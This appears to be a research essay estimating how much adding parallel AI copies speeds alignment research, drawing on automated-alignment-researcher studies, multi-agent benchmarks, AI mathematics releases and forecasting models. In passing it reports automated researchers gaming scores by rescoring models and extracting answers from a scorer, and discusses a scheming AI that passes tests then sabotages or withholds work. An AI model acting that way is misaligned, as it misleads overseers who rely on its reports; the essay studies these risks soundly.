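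The twelve AARs' week of work fits a λ of 1 and a λ of 0.2 equally well. With 120 AARs instead of 12, the 32B team would have reached its final score in about 17 hours if λ is 1 and in 4.4 days if λ is 0.2.

The elasticity is more useful for predicting how far a larger team would get by a deadline. If it stayed at 0.12, a thousand times as many AARs would raise the one-week score from about 22 to 50 if λ is 1, but to only 25 if λ is 0.2. The 72B run gives reason to doubt an extrapolation this large, because its score stopped rising altogether.

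### An experiment that would measure λ

Neither study varied the number of AARs while keeping everything else the same. Wen and colleagues used two teams of nine. Chen and colleagues used teams of five, eight and twelve, but on different problems or with different benchmarks. The parallel-labor exponent for AI copies doing alignment research has therefore not been measured.

The closest newer experiment comes from robotics. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent had its own robot, and the agents could copy successful approaches from one another. Larger teams found a reliable way to do a task much sooner. But because each additional agent came with another robot, the result doesn't show how much a laboratory would gain from adding AI researchers without adding equipment.

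To measure λ in alignment research, a laboratory could give the same problem to teams of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 copies of one model and record how long each team takes to reach a fixed result. Since the time needed for a fixed goal is proportional to I^(−λ), any two team sizes give an estimate:

λ = log(time for the smaller team / time for the larger team) / log(larger size / smaller size)

If one copy needs 64 hours to reach a fixed goal and 16 copies need 8, λ is log 8/log 16, or 0.75. If 256 copies need 4 hours, λ between 16 and 256 copies is 0.25. Experiments need to test several team sizes because λ may fall as teams grow, as Trammell of Epoch AI argued. Measuring time to a fixed goal also avoids having to choose a unit of progress.

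The goal must be hard enough to need many rounds of work. If a single copy could reach it in three half-hour training runs, even a thousand copies could hardly be more than three times as fast, and the estimate of λ would mostly reflect the length of a training run. The laboratory should also check each apparent success on fresh data, because a team of 256 makes many more attempts than one copy and is more likely to get a lucky score, which would make λ look too high. Chen and colleagues found 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods, and in 26 of them AARs sought a lucky score by scoring the same model again.

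The experiment needs two versions, which differ in how teams get computing power. In one, each copy has its own chips, as in both AAR studies. In the other, every team gets the same number of chips for experiments regardless of its size, which shows what extra copies add when hardware is scarce. The April study suggests varying the organization of teams as well, because two teams of the same size got very different results when only one had assigned directions. A value of λ measured for copies that all start from the same instructions might not apply to a well-organized laboratory.

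Each team size would need several runs. Suppose the time to reach the goal typically varies by a factor of two between identical teams. One run with a single copy and one run with 16 would then estimate λ with a standard error of about 0.35, too large to distinguish 0.2 from 0.6. Ten runs of each would reduce the error to about 0.11.

A large AI company could afford this. If one copy needed 100 hours and λ were 0.6, ten runs at each of the five sizes would take about 20,000 agent-hours, or roughly $450,000 at the April study's cost of $22 per agent-hour. A rougher estimate might need no new runs. The five AARs that worked without a forum could not see one another's results, so anyone with their logs could compare how quickly the best of one, two or five of them reached a given score.

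The experiment would have to be repeated on several problems, since the 32B and 72B runs differed greatly even with the same kind of team. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) calls for more benchmarks of AI safety research and lists suitable tasks, including finding hidden flaws in a model and making models resist jailbreaks. Scoring whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models is harder. The research programs discussed in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) would have to make this kind of judgment about each new generation of AI, so a laboratory could not simply record when a team had succeeded.

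## Parallel AI labor in other research and in software work

Researchers outside alignment have run some of the comparisons missing from the AAR studies. They have counted how often a language model repeats its own ideas and given the same task to teams of different sizes. AI laboratories also publish figures on how much work their agents now do. These results rarely give a value for the parallel-labor exponent λ, but they help show which tasks benefit from extra copies.

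### How often language models repeat their ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si and colleagues had a language model generate 4,000 research ideas on each topic they studied. They counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8, on a scale where identical ideas score 1. Only 200 of the 4,000 ideas were not duplicates. The number of non-duplicates grew more slowly as the run went on and eventually leveled off.

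If we treat each attempt as one copy's work, 4,000 times as many attempts gave 200 times as many ideas, an exponent of 0.64. That is the average over the whole run, but by the end the exponent was close to zero, because doubling the number of attempts would have added almost no ideas.

The count depends on the threshold, since a stricter definition of a duplicate would have left more distinct ideas. Four thousand proposals by people on one topic would also contain many duplicates, because each new idea has more earlier ones to resemble. The count also depends on how the model searches for ideas. *Nova* (2024) describes a procedure in which a model repeatedly plans, searches for more material and proposes ideas again. The procedure produced 3.4 times as many unique novel ideas as generation without it. Multiplying Si and colleagues' 200 distinct ideas by that factor would give 680, still only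 17 percent of 4,000.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares language models' ideas with those in published papers. For each paper, it reconstructs the earlier work that could have led to the main idea, has a model propose an idea from the same starting point, and classifies both ideas by the gap they address and the kind of contribution they offer. The models' ideas covered a substantially narrower range than the human ones. Some earlier studies, in which people judged ideas one at a time, found that models matched or approached human experts on novelty. Judging ideas individually can't detect a narrow range, because every idea in a narrow set can still look novel.

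A laboratory that runs thousands of copies of one model is replacing many people with something closer to one person, so it is appropriate here to compare the model's ideas with those of many different people. This may seem unfair, since one scientist who had to propose an idea for every paper in a field would probably also fall back on a few favorite strategies.

### Teams of agents on a fixed budget

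To test how much teamwork helps, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the simplest kind, the agents worked independently and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the second, the agents debated as equals. In the third, an orchestrator assigned and checked the work, and the fourth combined an orchestrator with debate. Every team had the same total computing budget as a single agent, so each member could do less.

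| Task | Success rate of a single agent | Best type of team | Worst type of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 percent | +81 percent | +57 percent |
| Finding information on the web | 32 percent | +9 percent | −35 percent |
| Office tasks | 63 percent | +6 percent | −11 percent |
| Command-line tasks | 34 percent | +2 percent | −19 percent |
| Fixing software | 52 percent | −2 percent | −15 percent |
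| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57 percent | −39 percent | −70 percent |

The changes are relative to the single agent. Averaged over all the tasks and types of team, they come to −0.3 percent.

Financial analysis divides naturally among agents. One can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's filings and a third considers the effect on its operations. To make an object in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, then moves the materials, then crafts the object. Teams divided these steps among a recipe researcher, an inventory checker and a crafter, although only the crafter was necessary, and spent much of their budget on messages.

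Kim and colleagues also varied team size from one to nine agents with two of Google's models. The weaker model did best with seven. With the stronger model, gains from teams with an orchestrator diminished beyond five agents.

These results are too pessimistic to serve as estimates of λ. A laboratory that adds copies normally also adds the computing power to run them, whereas Kim and colleagues divided a fixed amount among the agents. If each copy had its own budget, a laboratory could leave the extra copies idle, so a thousand copies need never do worse than one. The benchmarks also don't measure time. A team that succeeded as often as a single agent but finished in a third of the time would show no improvement in the table, even though λ is about speed. The study is more useful for identifying which kinds of work can be divided at all.

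One of its conclusions is that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks. If so, better models would gain less from working in teams. The evidence for this threshold is weaker than it looks. All the results come from six benchmarks, and when Kim and colleagues account for this, the term linking team size to a single agent's success in their statistical model is no longer a confirmed effect. Arithmetic also explains part of the pattern, since an agent that already succeeds 90 percent of the time has little room to improve.

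The study's finding that independent teams amplify errors 17-fold estimates the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, not an increase in their failure rate. Independent teams failed 63 percent of tasks, compared with 53 percent for single agents. Teams with an orchestrator failed about as often as single agents did.

Mixing different models did not clearly help. On the web task, mixed teams with an orchestrator scored an average of 12.6 percentage points below teams of only the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated as equals scored 2 points higher, which Kim and colleagues attribute largely to their stronger members. This counts somewhat against using models from several developers to offset the lack of variety among copies. But web questions have fixed answers, and a mix of models could be more useful for proposing research ideas.

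*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) takes its title from Fred Brooks's 1975 book, which argued that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. In its experiments, teams of agents built web applications. As teams grew, the total number of tokens they used kept increasing. The number used per agent fell until there were about eight agents, then rose because coordination took up more of the work.

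Teams of eight agents therefore have the lowest use per agent, but another team size may build an application faster or more cheaply. If four agents use 10 units each and eight agents use 8 units each, the larger team has a lower average but uses 60 percent more in total. To estimate λ, the experimenters would have to report how long teams of each size took to finish an application of the same quality.

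### Mathematics as a favorable case

OpenAI has used far larger teams of agents in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, which settled a question open for about 90 years. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes a *Scientific American* report that the proof took 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars in computing. The agents finished about 88 hours after the first one started, according to OpenAI's account in Willison (2026). Writing and checking the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, took another 17 hours.

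These figures aren't enough to estimate λ, because nobody ran the same search with fewer agents. A team of 1,000 would have taken about 37 days if λ is 1, but less than six days if λ is 0.2.

The episode also shows how rivals duplicate work. Willison recounts that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had spent almost a year on the problem with the help of AI and had a breakthrough in August. OpenAI started its agents on September 1, after hearing rumors that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and took a similar approach. The two groups then disagreed about credit. However efficiently OpenAI organized its 10,000 agents, they repeated some of the work Buckmaster and Alpöge had already done.

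OpenAI's next release, in October, relied on many separate attempts. An unreleased model produced 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and OpenAI said that almost every result came from one agent given one prompt. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on about 9 percent of them. According to OpenAI's breakdown, cited in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems, or about 234, and special cases of another 27 percent.

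Work of this kind can come close to a λ of 1. If each attempt takes three hours, one agent would need about 16 months to go through 4,000 problems in turn, while 4,000 agents would need three hours. The agents don't have to wait for one another or communicate, and they can't duplicate one another's work if each has a different problem. The nine in ten attempts that fail waste only computing power, as long as someone can tell which ones failed.

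That cost is modest. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each successful attempt took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost the same, the total per result, including failures, was about $1,100 to $11,000.

Running more agents does not in itself speed up any single problem. A mathematician interested in one of the 4,000 problems still has to wait three hours, and gets an answer sooner only if several agents can share the work or if one of several attempts succeeds. With 16,000 agents, each problem would get four attempts, each adding less than the one before. How much less depends on whether the model fails through bad luck or because it lacks the necessary ideas. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because OpenAI supplied prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

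Some of the problems were also less separate than they seemed. The solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, about whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other new results in the same release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used, and that OpenAI withdrew all three.

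The proofs were quick to check for the 42 percent of problems where OpenAI supplied a complete Lean proof, but understanding them takes longer. *Scientific American* expected mathematicians to need months to work through the release and find which proofs contained important new ideas. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians could use the ideas in all 372 papers to do new things if they understood them. He adds that the alternative is to leave the understanding to AI models as well. If later work has to build on these results and people insist on understanding them first, the pace of mathematics will depend on how fast people can understand them.

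### How far alignment resembles this

Parts of alignment research have the same structure. Chen and colleagues gave their AARs ten separate failures to fix, each with its own score. A laboratory could easily extend the list to a hundred and run a team on each with little loss from crowding. Theoretical questions that researchers can state as conjectures would suit this approach even better, because Lean could check the proofs.

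Most alignment results can't be checked as reliably. Suppose 4,000 attempts at alignment problems include 372 real successes, as in the mathematics release, and a test passes all of those plus 5 percent of the 3,628 failures. The test would pass 181 methods that don't work, about a third of all the methods it passed. With Lean, almost none would be bad. Such errors are a realistic concern, because AARs have extracted correct answers from a scoring system, and running more attempts doesn't lower the share of bad methods.

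Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement someone wrote. People still have to confirm that this statement expresses the original problem. For a famous conjecture, the statement may be only nine lines long, as it was for one result about the Riemann zeta function. This step would be much harder in alignment because nobody has a definition that short of an honest or obedient AI system.

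Solutions to alignment problems also have to work together. The solutions to all 234 mathematical problems can be correct at once, and a mistake in one doesn't affect unrelated ones. Ten alignment fixes, however, have to go into the same model, where training against deception might make the model refuse harmless requests or undo an earlier fix. A laboratory could find the fixes in parallel, but it would then have to combine and retest them, perhaps several times in sequence.

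A 9 percent success rate was impressive in mathematics, where researchers can publish the solved problems and leave the rest open. But if a developer solves only 9 percent of the problems that make a superintelligence dangerous, one unsolved problem may be enough to cause a disaster. The mathematics release is good evidence that parallel copies can produce many results quickly, but much weaker evidence about how soon they would solve every problem in a necessary set.

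### Output at successive stages of work

In most workplaces a product goes through several stages, and AI may speed up only some of them. For example, if AI tripled the amount of code a company's programmers write, the company might release only a third more software because people would still have to review and test the changes.

These increases correspond to an exponent of about 0.26. If that relation held for much larger changes, a thousand times as much coding would lead to about six times as many releases. The exponent isn't an estimate of λ, because it relates releases to coding rather than progress to the number of workers. But it shows that measuring output at an early stage can greatly overstate the gain in the final result.

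Unfinished work then piles up before the slow stage, as it did when OpenAI released hundreds of proofs that mathematicians may need months to understand. This backlog can grow even while research speeds up. Suppose a group thinks of ten hypotheses a month and tests eight. If AI helps it think of 20 but test only ten, the group completes 25 percent more tests, while its backlog grows by ten hypotheses a month instead of two. A longer list may help the group choose better hypotheses to test, but only if its members can tell which ones are promising.

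Alignment research has comparable stages. AARs propose and test methods on small models, people or other AI systems check the results, and developers try the best methods on a frontier model. The AARs in the April study were very productive at the first stage, but the method that Wen and colleagues tried on Claude Sonnet 4 made no clear difference. A laboratory could therefore run far more experiments and still make almost no additional improvements to its main model. Once experiments on small models are easy to run, the speed of progress depends on how quickly people can check the results and developers can test the methods on large models.

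### The laboratories' own figures

AI companies have begun to measure how much of their research their agents do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, examines how coding agents speed up the company's research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

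The speedup from a 46 percent success rate depends on how much work is left for researchers. If they had to do the other 54 percent of the tasks themselves and the agents' share took them no time, they would finish 1.85 times as fast. If checking each of the agents' attempts took a tenth as long as doing the task, the speedup would fall to about 1.6 times. In both cases the tasks that agents fail at limit the gain, as in Amdahl's law.

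Extra copies could help with those tasks if failures are random. At least one of four independent attempts at each task would succeed 91 percent of the time, though someone would have to recognize the successful one. If the agents always fail at the same 54 percent of tasks, even a thousand attempts would leave the success rate at 46 percent. The wide gap between monitoring and inference coding suggests that some failures are systematic, so the success rate with four attempts is probably well below 91 percent.

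By another of OpenAI's measures, its research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday in September. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this measure counts running time, not discoveries or successful experiments. An eight-hour run that ends in a failed experiment adds as much to the total as one that produces a breakthrough.

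Even if every agent workday were worth a human one, these agents would have made OpenAI's research labor only about four times as large. Research would then be four times as fast if λ is 1, 2.3 times as fast if λ is 0.6, and 1.3 times as fast if λ is 0.2. The 3.1 figure is the same for all three values of λ, so it isn't evidence for one over another.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarizes an Anthropic risk report from August, when Claude was already writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products and internal systems. Anthropic thought AI had made its AI research significantly faster, but did not yet believe it was twice as fast.

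Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, reached a higher figure using a different method. Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa agrees that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. But if each line is as useful as before, several standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Other people at METR disagree, and assuming that each line is as useful is a strong assumption, because AI systems may write longer code for the same purpose.

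The two figures can both be right, because Kwa estimates the increase in labor and Anthropic was judging the speed of research. In the Cobb-Douglas example with γ at 0.4, doubling labor without adding computing power for experiments makes research only 1.5 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research would require 3.2 times as much labor, and more if researchers also crowded one another.

Both companies recognize that progress needs its own measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, argues that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring it requires evidence from inside the companies. OpenAI's November report separates inputs, such as spending on agents, from outputs. But those outputs include lines of code changed and experiments run, which are inputs to discovery, and a laboratory could double both without learning anything.

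The gap is wider for alignment because these figures cover all AI research. A laboratory could publish the same totals while assigning nearly all its agents to making models more capable. It could learn more by recording how many agent-hours went to alignment and how long its teams took to fix failures that an outside auditor had chosen and hidden from them.

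## Expert judgments and forecasting models

Laboratories have not published records of that kind, so people estimating how much adding researchers would speed up alignment have relied mostly on judgment. Some work in the field and describe how it works. Others build models of automated AI research, for which they must choose an exponent for parallel labor.

### Whether alignment researchers "stack"

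In 2023, Nate Soares argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large wouldn't finish the job in about a quarter of the time, as it would if λ were 1. He had noticed that gifted newcomers nearly always started their own research directions. The research programs of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two early leaders of the field, didn't speed each other up, and John Wentworth's arrival didn't really speed up either one. Soares thought assistants and like-minded colleagues might make one such leader about twice as fast.

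Soares's explanation is that there are many possible directions and very few people with an intuition that could lead to a solution, so two of them rarely share a direction. Soares illustrated the consequence with a deliberately crude model in which every leading researcher's approach would succeed, but only after 30 years of study. The solution then arrives 30 years after the first of them started, however many others join.

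Soares's evidence is personal observation of a handful of people and a few failed attempts to get several capable leaders to work in the same direction. Soares acknowledged that someone else might succeed in uniting such leaders. He also acknowledged that real paths differ in length, so newcomers shorten the expected wait at least a little.

How much parallel paths shorten the time to success depends on how their lengths vary. One person who replied to Soares suggested an exponential distribution, in which a path that hasn't yet succeeded is as likely to succeed in its fortieth year as in its first. If the average is 30 years, the first of n independent paths succeeds after 30/n years on average, which is as good as perfect stacking. Another person replied that any approach probably needs some minimum time to pay off. The last row of the table adds a minimum of 10 years.

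| Length of each path | Average wait with 1 path | With 10 paths | With 1,000 paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 30 years | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| Exponential, averaging 30 years | 30 years | 3 years | 11 days |
| 10 years, plus an exponential time averaging 20 | 30 years | 12 years | 10 years |

In the last row, λ is 0.40 for the first tenfold increase and only 0.04 from there to a thousand. This case seems the most realistic of the three, and it supports Soares on very large workforces but not on small ones.

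The table also assumes that every path leads to a solution. Several respondents thought that most directions lead nowhere and that nobody can tell which ones until someone tries them. If each direction has a 2 percent chance of working, trying ten gives an 18 percent chance that at least one works, and trying a hundred gives an 87 percent chance. Extra researchers then make success more likely even if they don't make it come sooner.

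Other respondents questioned whether the pattern would last. Alignment was a young field in 2023, and it can make sense to explore many directions before concentrating on the best. Failed approaches also help later researchers, who can read about them instead of repeating them. One respondent blamed the field's habits, saying that people on the forums where much alignment research appeared enjoyed reinventing ideas in their own terms and won approval for it, whereas academic journals make authors build on earlier work. Another suggested that Soares's attempts had failed because good researchers are rarely good managers.

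These replies are as anecdotal as the original argument. But if habits or management caused the problem, a laboratory directing AI copies could avoid it more easily than a community of independent people could.

### Copies that stack too well

Copies of one model share their intuitions, so they don't face the obstacle that Soares described. A laboratory could assign a thousand of them to one approach without any leaving for another. In the August study by Chen and colleagues, nearly all the AARs ended up using the same kind of method, even when they had started from different ideas. Copies are therefore probably better than human leaders at combining their efforts on one approach, but worse at exploring alternatives.

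Whether that is good depends again on the length of the paths. Suppose a laboratory has a thousand copies, its model can generate five workable directions, and λ within each direction is 0.6. If all the copies work on one direction, progress there is 63 times as fast as with a single copy, whereas if 200 work on each, progress is 24 times as fast in all five.

If every path takes one researcher exactly 30 years, concentrating all the researchers on one path gives a solution in about six months, while spreading them across five takes 15 months. If the times are exponentially distributed with the same average, concentrating still takes about six months on average, but spreading out takes only three because one of the five paths is likely to be short. The laboratory can't know in advance which case it is in. Since some of the five paths may be dead ends, spreading out is probably safer unless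 the evidence clearly favors one path.

This all assumes that λ within a direction is as high as 0.6. If helpers can only double the speed of a line of research, as Soares guessed for human leaders, the copies would need 15 years to complete a path of fixed length. But Soares's guess was based on people helping people, and AARs already use one another's code and findings fairly easily.

### What a month of lead would buy

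Finnveden estimated in 2023 that each month of a developer's lead could supply the labor of 15,000 researchers working for 15 months. This estimate measures only the amount of labor and does not account for stacking.

The calculation starts with a model trained for a year on a quarter of the world's AI chips at the time. Running on those chips, copies of the model could produce about 23 million tokens a second. Finnveden assumed that 100 tokens do as much for alignment as one second of a human researcher's work, and that each copy produces them in ten parallel streams of ten tokens each. At 50 tokens a second per stream, a copy does five seconds of human work every second. It also works 24 hours a day instead of eight, so it completes 15 months of human work in a month.

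Such a copy uses 500 tokens a second, so the chips could run 46,000 of them. Finnveden's figure of 15,000 is about a third of that, apparently because the calculation includes the longer working day in each copy's speed but not in the total amount of labor.

The table converts both figures into progress, measured in years of work by today's field of about 600 people. The first two rows assume that every step of research runs 15 times as fast. The last two assume that more copies do the same amount of work at human speed, which is closer to the truth if experiments take as long as before.

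| Labor available for one month | Progress if λ is 0.2 | Progress if λ is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 copies, 15 times human speed | 2.4 years | 8.6 years |
| 46,000 copies, 15 times human speed | 3 years | 17 years |
| 225,000 copies at human speed | 3 months | 2.9 years |
| 690,000 copies at human speed | 4 months | 5.7 years |

The correction and the guess about tokens both matter less than the value of λ and whether experiments speed up. If one second of a researcher's work took 1,000 tokens instead of 100, and the extra tokens ran in parallel, the laboratory would have a tenth as many copies. Progress would fall by a factor of 4 at λ = 0.6 but only 1.6 at λ = 0.2.

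Finnveden also considered a model trained with a thousand times as much computing over four months, which would supply 1.5 million researchers instead of 15,000. This hundredfold increase in labor gives only 16 times the progress at λ = 0.6 and 2.5 times at λ = 0.2.

Finnveden acknowledged that the copies could achieve dramatically less if the methods for keeping the AI safe rely on human supervisors, who are few and slow. A developer would also have to limit itself to work it could be confident was safe, which may be much less than the work that actually is safe.

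### The exponent in Davidson and Houlden's model

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, gives the most explicit estimate of what parallel AI labor adds, using a model of capabilities research. It simulates what happens once AI can do all of an AI company's research. Software here means everything that improves AI apart from more computing power, including algorithms and training data. The simulation holds computing power constant, so progress comes from AI labor alone.

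Davidson and Houlden set λ at 0.6 to allow for crowding. They assume that labor accounts for half of software progress and experimental computing power for the other half, so they multiply λ by 0.5. If computing power stays fixed, the pace of progress is then proportional to the amount of parallel labor raised to the power 0.3. A thousandfold increase in labor therefore makes software progress about 8 times as fast. They consider exponents from 0.15 to 0.6, which give speedups of about 3 to 63 times.

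They treat faster copies differently from additional ones. In one example, AI replaces each researcher with 30 equally able systems that each think 30 times as fast. The additional systems multiply the rate of progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8. Faster thinking avoids crowding, but the research still depends on experiments, so the extra speed multiplies the rate by 30^0.5, or 5.5. The combined speedup is 15, about twice what a 900-fold increase in labor from additional copies alone would give.

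The labor share matters as much as λ. Epoch AI's researchers put computing power's share of research spending at about two thirds, which leaves one third for labor. Interviews that Davidson and Houlden cite suggest a higher labor share. The AI researchers interviewed thought that with a tenth of the computing power they would progress only 40 percent more slowly. If every further tenfold cut had the same effect, a thousand researchers sharing one researcher's computing power would each work at 22 percent of the normal pace, and together they would do 216 times as much as one researcher. That implies a labor share of 0.78.

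| Assumptions | Exponent for parallel labor | Speedup from 1,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| λ 0.2, labor share 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 times |
| λ 0.6, labor share one third | 0.2 | 4 times |
| λ 0.6, labor share 0.5 (Davidson and Houlden) | 0.3 | 8 times |
| λ 0.6, labor share 0.78 | 0.47 | 25 times |
| λ 0.6, labor share 1 | 0.6 | 63 times |

The first row uses the average λ that Sequeira and Neves found in published studies. Some of those studies measure research effort by spending, which includes equipment as well as labor, so multiplying by a labor share may count part of the loss twice.

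All the rows assume that labor can always replace some computing power, although less and less efficiently. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* presents the counterargument that if the elasticity of substitution is about 0.83 instead of 1, even unlimited labor of unlimited ability would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. If labor and computing power are equally important at the start, a thousandfold increase in labor would give a tenfold speedup, or fivefold after accounting for crowding at λ = 0.6. A modest change in the elasticity therefore matters little for a thousandfold increase in labor but a great deal for much larger increases.

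### How well supported the exponent is

Soon after the paper appeared, a critic objected that its mathematics looked much more rigorous than its evidence. The critic saw no justification for the estimate of diminishing returns to parallel labor, and noted that an important part of the forecast rested on guesses by five laboratory employees. Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code and that the paper calls its inputs uncertain, but agreed to remove the word "exactly" from a description of what the paper forecast.

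The criticism of the exponent seems fair. Davidson and Houlden devote pages to the returns to research effort, r, and only a few lines to parallel labor, which they list as "less important". It is less important for their purposes, because they study AI that improves itself, but it matters more than r for a laboratory adding copies under a capability cap.

Davidson's replies to other readers raise a bigger problem for such a laboratory. The model represents smarter AI as more copies, and it keeps the exponent the same however many there are. Davidson called this "unrealistic in the extreme" for literal copies, but defended it because most of the simulated increase stands for greater intelligence, which might continue to be useful. Under a cap, the copies are literal and their intelligence is fixed, so that defense doesn't apply. The figure of 8 for a thousandfold increase is therefore more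 likely to be too high than the model suggests, at least where computing power is as scarce as Davidson and Houlden assume.

Other forecasters have chosen similar values for λ. The AI Futures Project's model uses about 0.5 for parallel coding work. Another forecaster used 0.7 but took that number from an earlier model of Davidson's, so these values are not all independent.

### The case for experiments

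Epoch AI's researchers have argued that more modeling will not settle these questions. The data are poor, because a count of papers on language models leaves out ideas that came from computer vision, and a count of one company's staff leaves out what the company learned from universities. The standard formula may also be unreliable here, since economists developed it for research effort that grows slowly.

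Epoch AI's researchers propose experiments. A company could assign computing budgets to its researchers at random and see how much less the ones with small budgets discover. It could also test how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Both would help measure labor's share, which is half of Davidson and Houlden's exponent. They admit that the second experiment may need a frontier-sized training run, which few organizations can afford.

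Trammell proposes an experiment to measure λ. Larger and larger groups of AI agents would work on the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and the experimenters would measure how far each group got in a fixed time. They could also test how large a group can get before most added agents duplicate work, and whether better coordination software raises that limit.

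Trammell wants such experiments to separate the effects of crowding and depletion. Comparing groups only at a fixed deadline mixes the two, but the experimenters could separate them by also recording when each group reached the same result.

### Revisions in 2026

Forecasters have since revised their models to give extra copies a smaller role. *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, separates coding from research taste, which is skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. In this model, more coding labor helps less and less because a company runs short of computing power for experiments. The fastest simulated progress comes from improving taste, which makes each experiment more valuable. But the update also mentions that a company with vast amounts of labor could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

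In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised Lifland's estimate of the value of a top researcher's taste from 3.7 to 4 times that of a median researcher's. All copies of a model have the same taste, so a laboratory under a cap can't improve it by adding more copies. It would gain more by making sure that the model it copies has excellent taste in alignment research before the cap begins.

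The AI Futures Project also changed its model to simulate the training runs that put software improvements into effect, which slowed the forecast somewhat. Halstead also allowed for serial bottlenecks that nobody has thought of, by requiring the step from automated coding to AI that matches top experts in nearly everything to take at least six months in a quarter of the simulations. Both changes leave λ the same but add time that more copies can't remove.

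The forecasts then moved sharply earlier. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

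This is the best evidence so far that AI labor speeds up research at a leading company, but it doesn't determine the exponent. METR's central figures imply that AI by itself has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That speedup would require 2.4 times as much effective labor if the exponent is 0.6, 6 times as much if it is 0.3, and 34 times as much if it is 0.15. AI at Anthropic also became more capable over the period, so even an accurate count of labor would not isolate the effect of having more workers.

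### Whether the numbers transfer to alignment

All these models describe work on AI capabilities. Two differences suggest that alignment could benefit more from extra labor. Some alignment work needs little computing power, so labor's share may be well above a half. For purely conceptual work the share would be close to 1, and a workforce 1,000 times larger would speed up research 63-fold at λ = 0.6, compared with 8-fold if the share were a half. Alignment has also had far fewer researchers than capabilities, so copies might find more good ideas that nobody has tried.

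But Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses to help people understand developments or to make sure the AI is safe. Although this work interrupts capabilities research, it is a large part of alignment research.

Capabilities researchers can usually train a model, test it on a benchmark and try again. But they face problems of evaluation too, which Carlsmith finds somewhat reassuring. Companies want AI to do many kinds of work that are hard to check, so they will spend heavily on better ways of checking it, and alignment researchers can use the results. However, so much capabilities research has a clear score that companies might automate it long before they solve the harder problems. A capability cap would help by limiting how far capabilities advance while researchers work on evaluation.

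Carlsmith distinguishes judging a piece of research from judging the process that produced it. To judge the research, people can read a proof or rerun an experiment, perhaps with AI assistance, although Carlsmith doubts that such assistance would let an average crowdworker judge new work in string theory. To judge the process, they can test the AI researcher on problems with known answers and work out whether its reliability should extend to problems without known answers.

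The second approach suits identical copies especially well. Once a laboratory had established that one copy does trustworthy conceptual research, it would not need to assess the other 999, so human checking would no longer have to grow with output. Carlsmith thinks this kind of behavioral study could be extremely powerful if the AI isn't scheming, meaning hiding its aims in order to gain power. A scheming AI could behave well on the test problems and then sabotage its work on other problems or withhold its best work, and all its copies might do the same.

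*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that automating alignment research may fail even if the AI systems aren't scheming. Researchers can't directly test whether a system that is reliable on problems they can check is also reliable on problems they can't. They would need either a theory that predicts how AI systems generalize or better methods of supervision, and both remain open problems.

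### When more evidence adds only confidence

Bowkis and colleagues describe the goal of automated alignment research as an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is not scheming. To produce one, researchers must combine many results that could be wrong for the same reasons. Copies of one model share their training, human reviewers share biases, and groups of papers may rest on the same assumption.

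Ten papers could each offer evidence that a new AI system isn't scheming. If they all depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory is wrong, all ten fail.

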